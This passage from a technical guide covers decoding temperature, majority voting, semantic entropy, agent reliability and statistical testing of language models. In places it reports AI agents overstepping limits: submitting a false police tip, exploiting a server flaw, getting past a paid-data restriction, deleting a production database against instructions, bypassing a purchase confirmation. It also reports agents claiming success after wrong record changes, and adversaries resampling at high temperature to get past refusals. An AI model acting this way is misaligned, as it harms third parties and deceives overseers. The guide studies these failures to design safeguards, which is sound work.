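The weighted vote did better than picking the highest-scoring sample when the right answer was fairly common among the samples, and worse when it was rare. Over all 441 problems, the two methods were close, at 38.0% for the weighted vote and 36.5% for the highest-scoring sample. Many of the right answers that appear only after extra sampling are rare, so they add to coverage without winning the vote.

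A right answer can also come from wrong reasoning. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 examine one sample with the right answer for each of 195 problems, without telling it which answers were right. It judged the reasoning sound in only 12. Some of its objections may be unfair, because about 12% concerned facts the text left unclear, but human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked. By contrast, Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions with right answers and found the reasoning correct in 96. On the geometry problems, a checker that required valid reasoning would probably find far fewer solutions than the coverage of 68.9% suggests. Someone who needs the derivation as well as the number can't rely on a winning vote to show that the derivation is right.

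### Measuring disagreement by meaning

Even when a vote can't produce the right answer, disagreement among the samples is a useful warning. Wang and colleagues found that the winning answer was right more often when a larger share of the samples agreed on it.

For answers written as sentences, measuring agreement takes more work, because the same answer can have many wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning:

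1. Draw about ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A language model can judge this.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

The formula is the same as for token entropy, but with each group's share of the answers in place of the token probabilities. The result, called semantic entropy, is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and higher if they are spread over many meanings. The original method also uses the model's token probabilities, but counting the answers works about as well, so customers who see only a model's text can use the method too.

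Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, illustrate the idea with the question "What is the capital of Canada?" Suppose a model answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Half of the answers mean Toronto and a quarter mean each of the others, so the entropy is

$$-(0.5\log 0.5 + 0.25\log 0.25 + 0.25\log 0.25) \approx 1.04.$$

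If the model instead answers "Ottawa", "Ottawa is the capital" and "It's Ottawa", there is one group and the entropy is zero. An entropy based on exact wording would be 1.39 for the first set and 1.10 for the second, so the consistent answers would look almost as doubtful as the scattered ones.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. A score of 0.79 is good enough for choosing which answers to check more closely, but many wrong answers will still have lower entropy than right ones.

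Grouping can also go wrong. A model asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different answers, so it flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

A longer text needs another step because two biographies of the same person may simply mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then generated new answers to those questions and measured how much the answers varied.

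Later research found a weakness in this approach for long texts. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a series with the false claims that immediately followed. In small Qwen3 models, the later claims were nearly four times as numerous, but their semantic entropy was about 30% lower. Once a false claim is in the text, the model continues from it as if it were true. If a claim has high entropy, an operator should therefore also check the claims that follow it, even if their entropy is low.

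### Mistakes the model repeats every time

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that appears in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, not systematic ones, such as a misconception the model learned in training.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats across samples in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. Scores below 0.5 are possible because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy by definition, while some right answers vary across samples.

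Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones. As models improve, voting and entropy may therefore fail to reveal a growing share of their remaining mistakes. Tan and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, so this may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

Li and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B gave the same answer in all ten samples for about 12% of its errors on one set of questions. If a model with that rate gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, an operator who accepts only unanimous answers will still accept about 24 wrong ones.

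They tried to reduce such errors by training models to phrase their answers in more varied ways. They hoped that a model that knows the answer would change only the wording, while one that doesn't would start to give different answers. Their combined training method improved AUROC for all three models on all three sets of questions. The largest improvement was from 0.73 to 0.84, but ordinary training on the same task raised that score to 0.80. Only people who can train the model can use the method.

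Asking the same question in several ways can expose some of the errors that a single wording would repeat. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear under another wording from errors that recur however the question is worded. (The paper calls the recurring errors "confabulations", whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for arbitrary errors.)

### Adding a different model

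If three models are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, a majority of the three is right 78.4% of the time. But if all three are right or wrong together on half of the questions, the majority is right 74.2% of the time, which is half the gain over a single model.

Real models often fail on the same problems. Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B with Gemma-7B, a small Google model, on 128 problems from MATH. On 38 of them, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. If their failures had been independent, mixing samples from the two models would have raised the success rate by five percentage points, but the actual gain was 1.6. As with the AI judges discussed earlier, enlarging the panel can add little. Bay and Yearick cite a study in which nine judge models were worth only about two independent votes.

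Mixing samples from different models can even make the final answer worse. When Yue and Qu replaced four of 16 samples from one model with samples from a weaker one, coverage rose from 80.3% to 81.0%, but accuracy fell from 59.3% to 57.9%. The test had only 81 problems, so the drop in accuracy amounts to about one problem.

A second model may be more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for voting, because two models can fail on the same question but give different wrong answers. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen repeated one error in every sample. Comparing the two models' answers should therefore reveal disagreement on most of the other questions, although it won't show which model, if either, is right.

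### When to vote and when to abstain

Requiring strong agreement prevents many of the errors an ordinary vote would make. Suppose the operator returns an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agree. On the problem where 45% of samples give the same wrong answer and 35% are right, this rule gives no answer 97% of the time. But if 95% of samples give the same answer, the rule returns it 99% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

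An operator can set up such a rule as follows:

1. Check that the answers are comparable. Voting suits numbers, labels, multiple-choice options and short facts. For a longer text, compare the answers to questions about its individual claims instead.
2. Collect questions like those the system will face, with known answers, and draw about 40 samples for each. Measure the accuracy of a vote with 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 samples. If voting does no better than a single sample, don't use it.
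3. Choose the smallest number of samples beyond which accuracy barely improves. Ten is a sensible starting point, and more than a few dozen will rarely be worth the cost.
4. Set the minimum level of agreement, or the maximum semantic entropy. For each possible limit, count the wrong answers the system would return and the questions it would decline. A stricter limit makes sense if a wrong answer costs much more than asking a person.
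5. In use, return the most common answer if it meets the limit. Otherwise abstain, and give the question to a person or look up the answer in a reliable source. Don't keep drawing new batches until one meets the limit, because each batch is another chance for a wrong answer to get through.
6. If a mistake would be costly, check even unanimous answers against a reliable source or have an expert review them. A different model can help choose which to check first, but agreement between two models isn't proof that they are right.

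## Releasing a single answer or action unchecked

When a chatbot displays its reply as the model writes it, or an agent acts on a live system, the first sample takes effect before anyone has checked it. The operator can try to make a bad sample less likely, or change the setup so a check can come first.

### Greedy decoding or sampling for one answer

Lowering the temperature seems the obvious precaution, because an unlikely token can do damage when nothing filters the output. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with the average of 16 to 128 samples at temperature 1. They tested GPT-4-Turbo and six open models. The table shows three of them, with the greedy score first and the sampling average second:

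| Benchmark | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.6, 84.1 | 58.5, 31.8 | 67.7, 48.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5, 83.8 | 67.6, 64.4 | 83.5, 72.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 82.6, 82.4 | 47.8, 50.7 | 64.4, 61.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 49.6, 50.1 | 26.8, 29.2 | 18.2, 19.1 |

Greedy decoding usually did better than sampling. The gap was by far the largest on programming, where one wrong token can break a program. On AlpacaEval, sampling did slightly better for six of the seven models. The differences on multiple-choice questions were small. Song and colleagues cite Renze and Guven (2024), who found that varying the temperature between 0 and 1 had no statistically significant effect on such questions.

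These samples came from the full distribution, without top-p or any other trimming, so they included the long tail of absurd tokens. Trimming would probably have narrowed the gap.

Models that reason at length can do worse with greedy decoding because they fall into loops. Once a model has repeated a passage, it becomes more likely to repeat it again, and greedy decoding never picks the less likely token that would end the loop. In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), a small reasoning model solved 61.7% of a set of math problems with greedy decoding and 73.3% at a temperature of 0.6. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar effect in Qwen3-32B compressed to two bits per parameter. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 cut the share of looping answers from 28.8% to 18.0% and raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. The higher temperature didn't fix the looping in a smaller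 model compressed the same way, which looped on almost every problem at both settings.

The effect isn't always large. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared greedy decoding with a temperature of 0.6 on two models. At the higher temperature, Llama 3.1 8B, a non-reasoning model, fell from 66.7% to 60.0% on mathematics, while a small reasoning model rose from 95.0% to 97.2% on logic puzzles. *3DCodeBench* (2026), which asks models to write code for 3D objects, found no clear difference between temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1 for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. But greedy decoding made the smaller Gemini models use many more thinking tokens, with Flash Lite using about 63,000 per object.

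Very high temperatures are harder to justify. A temperature of 2 gave the worst results for every Gemini model in that test. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) hid short facts in novels of up to a million tokens and had models retrieve them. At temperature 1, the trimming method made little difference. At temperature 1.5 and a million tokens, models retrieved 73% of the facts with min-p, 59% with top-p and 48% with no trimming. According to the paper, a longer text makes the model less sure of the answer, and a loose trimming rule then lets wrong digits through.

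For a single unchecked answer in mathematics or code, greedy decoding or a low temperature is a reasonable choice if the model answers without long reasoning. For reasoning models, providers usually recommend temperatures of 0.6 to 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), and that range is a reasonable place to start. Some hosted models reject custom temperatures, so their customers have to use the default.

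### The same mistake every time

Greedy decoding removes errors that appear in only a few samples, but it repeats an error every time if that error is the model's most common answer. Suppose 900 customers ask a question that the model answers correctly in 98% of samples. Another 100 ask about a refund deadline, and 60% of samples give the same wrong date. Sampling misinforms about 18 customers in the first group and 60 in the second, or 78 in all. If greedy decoding returns the most common answer each time, it misinforms nobody in the first group and all 100 in the second.

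If 60% of samples were right about the deadline instead, sampling would misinform 58 customers and greedy decoding would misinform none. Which method is better depends on how often the model's most likely answer is right.

Greedy decoding can miss the most common answer because it picks the most probable token at each step, not the most probable conclusion. Suppose a model starts with method A 40% of the time and methods B and C 30% each, and only B and C lead to the right answer. Greedy decoding chooses A and is always wrong, while a single sample would be right 60% of the time. Something similar may have happened in the bike-trip problem from the previous section, where greedy decoding gave 40 and two samples reached 25 by different routes.

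An error the model makes every time is easier to find and fix than one it makes only sometimes. A tester who asks about refunds once will get the wrong deadline, and can then add the right one to the prompt. But until somebody notices the error, every customer who asks will get the wrong deadline, and asking again to make sure will produce the same answer.

### Refusals at high temperature

Temperature can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts from three datasets. They recorded which prompts each model refused with greedy decoding, then drew ten samples for each prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2.

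At temperature 2, an average of 91.9% of the samples for those prompts were still coherent refusals. The lowest figure was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on one dataset. Some refusals were replaced by gibberish, so the model complied less often than the drop in refusals suggests.

The risk looks larger over several samples. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples at temperature 2. At temperature 1, the range was 3.2% to 17.2%. Some of these non-refusals were harmless, since models also refuse some harmless requests. But an adversary who tries repeatedly has a better chance of getting a harmful reply than someone who tries once.

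Refusals are vulnerable to sampling randomness because they depend heavily on the first few words. Of 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to harmful prompts in one dataset, 87 began with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of its samples differed from the greedy opening within the first four tokens. About half of those used different wording to refuse, and the rest didn't match any known refusal opening.

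Howard and colleagues' remedy uses the greedy response as a check before release:

1. The model begins a reply with greedy decoding, and the software compares it with a list of common refusal openings.
2. As soon as the text can no longer match any of them, the software discards it and samples a new reply at the chosen temperature.
3. If the text still matches, the model finishes the greedy reply, and the user gets that refusal.

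This method preserved 98.3% of greedy refusals at temperature 2. The share of refused prompts that got at least one non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. For prompts that the model was willing to answer, the median response time rose by between 2.2% and 4.3%, because a few tokens are usually enough to rule out a refusal. Generating the whole greedy reply first would nearly double the response time. At least 98.1% of the prompts without a greedy refusal were still sampled at high temperature as usual.

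The method can't make the model better at deciding which prompts to refuse. If greedy decoding would answer a harmful prompt, the software lets the model answer it, and if greedy decoding refuses a harmless one, the user gets the refusal. The method also depends on the list of openings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the software failed to recognise about a fifth of the greedy refusals, although most of the samples it then drew were refusals anyway.

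An operator who doesn't need a temperature of 2 can get much of the benefit of a check by sampling at a lower temperature. Llama-3.1-8B kept 98.5% to 99.7% of its greedy refusals at temperature 1 without any extra check, compared with about 92% at temperature 2.

### Less randomness only where an error is costly

Howard and colleagues' software decides once per reply whether to use randomness. Selective sampling, the method in *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025), makes that decision at every token, because a random choice of wording may be harmless, while a random digit in a calculation can ruin the answer.

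They define the risk of sampling after a given text $x$ as

$$\text{risk}(x) = R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\left[R(x,v)\right],$$

where $R$ is 1 if greedy decoding from that point reaches the right final answer and 0 if it doesn't, and $v$ is a randomly drawn next token. In one of their examples, the model is adding up the cost of sports equipment and has just written "So the cleats cost". If it continues with 20, it reaches the right total of 115. If it continues with 30, it ends up with 105. With a 70% chance of drawing 20 and a 30% chance of drawing 30, the risk would be 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

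Troshin and colleagues looked for the risky positions in solutions that greedy decoding had got right. At each position, they tried the most probable alternative tokens and completed each version greedily. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the risk from the model's internal state. During generation, the model takes the top token wherever the classifier predicts a high risk and samples with min-p everywhere else.

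With the classifier, Llama 3.1 8B gave more accurate answers on three sets of mathematics problems than with min-p alone, for the same amount of variety. The difference was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and grew at higher ones. The classifier was trained only on problems that greedy decoding had solved, so it has no obvious way to help where the greedy token is the mistake. Training it also requires problems with known answers and access to the model's internals. A tutor who wants varied explanations with correct arithmetic might find that worthwhile, but someone who only needs a number has little reason to do it.

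### Agents that succeed once and then fail

Errors compound over an agent's steps as they do over tokens. If a job takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds only about 61% of the time. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its success rate rises to about 78%. It can repair some mistakes, for example by repeating a failed search, but not others, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

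Customers also need an agent to succeed repeatedly. An early measurement of this came from tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark that simulates customer service. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites its finding that GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single run but only 25% on all eight runs. If the agent had the same chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight, so it was probably reliable on some tasks and usually failed others. That pattern is easier to manage than an agent that is equally unreliable on every task.

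Newer agents still have a large gap. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 tasks, such as issuing a refund or changing a hotel booking. After each run, a program checked whether the right records, and only those, had changed.

| Model | One run | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

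Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by nine percentage points when measured on a single run, and by 30 points when a task counted as solved only if all 20 runs succeeded. The average success rate therefore badly understates the difference for someone who needs the same job done every day. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of tasks at least once, but that would help only an operator who could check each attempt and undo the bad ones.

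On average across models, the main problem in 10.3% of failed runs was that the agent had changed the records incorrectly, sometimes while reporting success. By these figures, this was the main problem in about 0.7% of all runs for Claude Opus 5 and 22% for o3-pro, an older model. Incorrect changes may be more common than these rates suggest because Li and colleagues gave each failed run only one label.

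### Removing the randomness from an agent

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested whether sampling causes this inconsistency. They ran each task three times in OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop. For the deterministic runs, they combined greedy decoding with kernels that give the same result for any batch size.

| Agent | Sampling: one run | Sampling: all three | Deterministic: one run | Deterministic: all three |
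|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 29.3% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% | 15.2% | 29.0% | 20.5% |

Two agents became more reliable and one became less so. Even without sampling, all three sometimes solved a task and then failed it on a later run, probably because the desktop doesn't behave identically every time. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered the share of tasks solved on all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%.

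Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state exactly what counted as success, the share that a GPT-5 agent solved on all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude's share rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. Most users would probably see smaller gains, because the researchers took the missing details from the programs that grade the tasks, which ordinary users don't have. Still, an agent may interpret an ambiguous instruction differently on each run, and changing the temperature doesn't supply the missing information about what the user meant.

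Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found a similar pattern across 15 models. They set the temperature to 0 where they could and left reasoning models at their defaults. The agents still often succeeded on some of the five runs and failed on others. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Over two years of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy.

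### Actions that took effect before anyone checked

An unreliable agent does more damage when its actions take effect immediately. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended model actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved homicide, and the model submitted an invented sighting. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out forms.

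The tip ended up in spam, and police did not pass it on for investigation. No one detected and reported it for about two months. Other cases in Anthropic's report include exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around a restriction on paid data. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

A more serious case came from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it ran with the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's generally released models switched off.

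These incidents are evidence about the risk of releasing actions unchecked, since in each case the agent could affect an outside system before any check had to approve the action. They aren't evidence about the effect of temperature, because they don't compare temperature settings. A greedy agent with the same access and instructions might have submitted the same form, perhaps on every run.

### Making an action checkable

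The most direct safeguard is to have the agent produce a draft. If an agent can write an email but not send it, a person or program can inspect the text before it goes out. Drafting also lets the operator use the methods from earlier sections, such as sampling five drafts and choosing one.

A dry run lists the changes a command would make without making them. In the earlier database example, the list would have included the 400 records before the agent deleted them. Once someone approves the list, the software must make exactly those changes. If the agent starts the task again instead, the second run is a new sample and may delete different records. The data can also change between the dry run and the real one, so the software should stop if the records no longer match the list.

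If an action can be undone, the check can come after it, as long as the effect isn't yet permanent. For example, a mail server can hold every message for ten minutes, and a database can keep deleted records for 30 days. Someone has to find the mistake within that time, so keeping records for 30 days would not have helped with a mistake that took two months to find. Undoing an action also doesn't help once an outsider has seen or acted on the result.

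Some actions, such as a payment to a stranger, can't be realistically tested beforehand or undone. Requiring approval lets a person judge the action before it happens. About 0.8% of calls in Anthropic's earlier study were irreversible, so stopping only for those would interrupt someone less than once per 100 calls on average. If 1% of the proposed actions are wrong and the reviewer catches nine out of ten mistakes, about one wrong action per 1,000 proposed still gets through.

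The software must enforce these rules, because a request in the prompt only influences what the agent samples. Rabanser and colleagues cite two such failures. Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made an unauthorized purchase that bypassed the user's confirmation. Account permissions that prevent the agent from deleting the database would work like the shields described earlier.

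An automatic check can run at the same point. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for its test environments that detects escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task matters because each retry would give the agent another chance to get past the classifier.

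Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring more reliability from agents with more autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful when someone reviews its work but unacceptable when nobody does. They also keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

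### Randomness that is worth having without a checker

Some tasks have no single right output and call for variety. If 100 people ask a chatbot to name their new bakery, greedy decoding may give all of them the same name. Each answer is fine by itself, but together they are of little use because the bakeries need different names. Rabanser and colleagues accept that repeating the same steps every time may be undesirable in open-ended creative work.

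On creative tasks, sampling can add variety with little loss of quality. Song and colleagues tested models on WildBench, a set of real user requests, and found that Llama-3-8B scored 42.2 on creative tasks with greedy decoding and 42.4 with sampling. On coding tasks, sampling lowered its score from 24.1 to 16.0. But Qwen2-7B lost about eight points with sampling on creative tasks too, so operators should compare the two settings on the model they plan to use.

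Long texts need more care. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem*, the trimming rule barely affected the quality of 16,000-token stories at temperature 1. At a higher temperature, some stories became incoherent, but top-nσ kept quality about the same as at temperature 1. This rule keeps only tokens whose raw scores are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest.

Fairness can be another reason for randomness. Suppose two applicants have equally good claims to the last place on a course. A model might give the first name on the list a probability of 51% and the second 49%, only because of their order. Greedy decoding would then choose the first applicant every time, despite the tiny difference. Sampling at temperature 1 would nearly remove the unfairness. But the model's probabilities could just as easily be 80% and 20%, and then sampling would still strongly favour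 the first applicant without either of them knowing.

It is better not to use the model for the draw. People can decide whether the claims are equal, with a model's help if they like, and an ordinary random number generator can then give each applicant exactly a 50% chance. The losing applicant can check the record of the draw, even though nobody can check whether the winner was the "right" one.

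## Testing a system whose behaviour varies between runs

If a model's outputs vary, testing each prompt once can miss failures that many users will see. In *Output Scouting*, Bell and Fonseca (2024) asked Llama-3-8B 1,000 times whether to ignore a court summons for a civil lawsuit. Six of the answers could have seriously harmed someone who followed them. A tester who asked once would have missed the problem 99.4% of the time, and one who asked 100 times would still have missed it 55% of the time.

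### How stable refusals are

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model refuses a harmful request in some runs and answers it in others. The paper was first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. Larsen gave 876 requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and ran each request 20 times per model, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then classified each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

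Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label over the 20 runs. The table shows the share that did so over the five runs at each temperature:

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

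Temperature 1 had the least stable labels but also the lowest average compliance, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some replies may have been too incoherent to help with the request. A benchmark that reported only the average would have made temperature 1 look safest.

The effect of temperature on average safety varies by model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on Mistral-based ones. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) collected about 322,000 replies from nine models at six temperatures. For vulnerable models, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53% at temperature 1, even when the average success of attacks changed only modestly.

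Many of the changes in Larsen's study were between a refusal and a partial answer. Counting partial answers as refusals cut the average share of unstable requests from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were much less stable than other kinds, probably because it is less clear whether the model should refuse them.

The judge also added some noise, because it ran at its default temperature of 1. It gave mixed labels for nine of the 154 requests where Qwen 2.5's replies were identical in all five runs at temperature 0, but for only one of 643 such requests with Llama. When Larsen kept only the labels on which Claude and a second judge agreed, the share of unstable requests for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This filter may have removed real borderline cases as well as mistakes, but considerable instability remained. Larsen tested only small models, so the largest may behave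 differently.

### How many runs each prompt needs

Larsen compared single runs of Llama with the majority label over five runs at the same temperature. The two agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Using the majority of three runs at temperature 1 raised agreement to 94.8%. Larsen recommends one run with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling runs from several temperatures.

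These numbers of runs may be enough to find a model's usual response, but not its rare failures. Under a majority vote, a request that gets a harmful reply in two of five runs still counts as refused. If a prompt produces a harmful reply 5% of the time, ten runs have only about a 40% chance of revealing it. The comparison also can't show whether five runs are enough, because it treats the majority result of those five runs as correct.

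Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a short test can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any trick to get round refusals, first once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply:

| Model | One greedy run | 10,000 samples |
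|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An AI judge decided which replies were harmful. If it wrongly flagged an average of one harmless reply in 10,000, then with 10,000 samples per request, 63% of requests would have at least one flagged reply even if the model never gave a harmful one. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's replies.

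### What a clean test rules out

A test without failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system completes $n$ test runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 300 such runs, the failure rate could still be almost 1%. A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

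A popular service may be used a million times a day, so a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use could happen once a day on average. Testers need about three million runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than that.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that safety benchmarks are still useful despite such limits. If a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a common benchmark, the odds that its failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise about 14-fold. The odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. The benchmark is therefore useful for common failures, but not for rare catastrophic ones.

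Large tests can also separate models that look equally good in small ones. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used evaluations of a million runs on variations of a school mathematics problem. One model failed about once in 3,900 runs and another about once in 1,600. In a test of 300 runs, both would usually get a perfect score.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples by using a second version of the model, which they adjust internally to make harmful replies more common. They draw $k$ samples from this unsafe version and estimate the original model's failure rate as

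$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give to reply $x_i$, and $h$ is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 200 of 1,000 samples are harmful, and each is 2,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version as from the original. The original model's estimated failure rate is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000.

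This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. It requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a hosted model can't use it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for models whose internals the tester can't see.

### Forecasting the worst case among many prompts

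Even an accurate failure rate for every test prompt leaves out the prompts nobody tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how badly a model will do on the worst prompt in a large deployment. With 1,000 test prompts, the method works as follows:

1. Draw the prompts from the same source as those expected in use.
2. For each prompt, estimate the probability $p$ that a single reply shows the unwanted behaviour.
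3. Convert each probability to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
4. Take the ten highest scores. About one prompt in 1,000 should score above the highest, and one in 100 above the tenth. Plot the logarithms of these fractions against the scores and fit a straight line.
5. To forecast the worst of $n$ prompts, extend the line to the score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed, and convert that score back to a probability.

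If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks $-\log_{10} p$ by the same factor. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million ($10^{-6}$), and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). Then $-\log_{10} p$ has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, so it should shrink to 2.67 among 10,000 prompts and 1.78 among 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore fail with probability $10^{-1.78}$, or about once in 60 attempts.

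Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would make the model fail more than half the time.

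Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast depends on the line staying straight far beyond the test data and on the test set including the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while a deployment of ten billion will include about 100.

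One test of the method used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. A low forecast is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially if attackers can change their prompts after the test, but a high one is a good reason to delay release.

### Why new prompts are worth more than repeats

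A tester with a budget of 1,000 runs could try 1,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts ten times each. To compare these plans, let $s$ be the average failure rate and $r$ the correlation between two attempts on the same prompt. The result of each attempt has variance $s(1-s)$, and each pair has covariance $r\,s(1-s)$. With $n$ attempts, each is paired with $n-1$ others, so the variance of their average is

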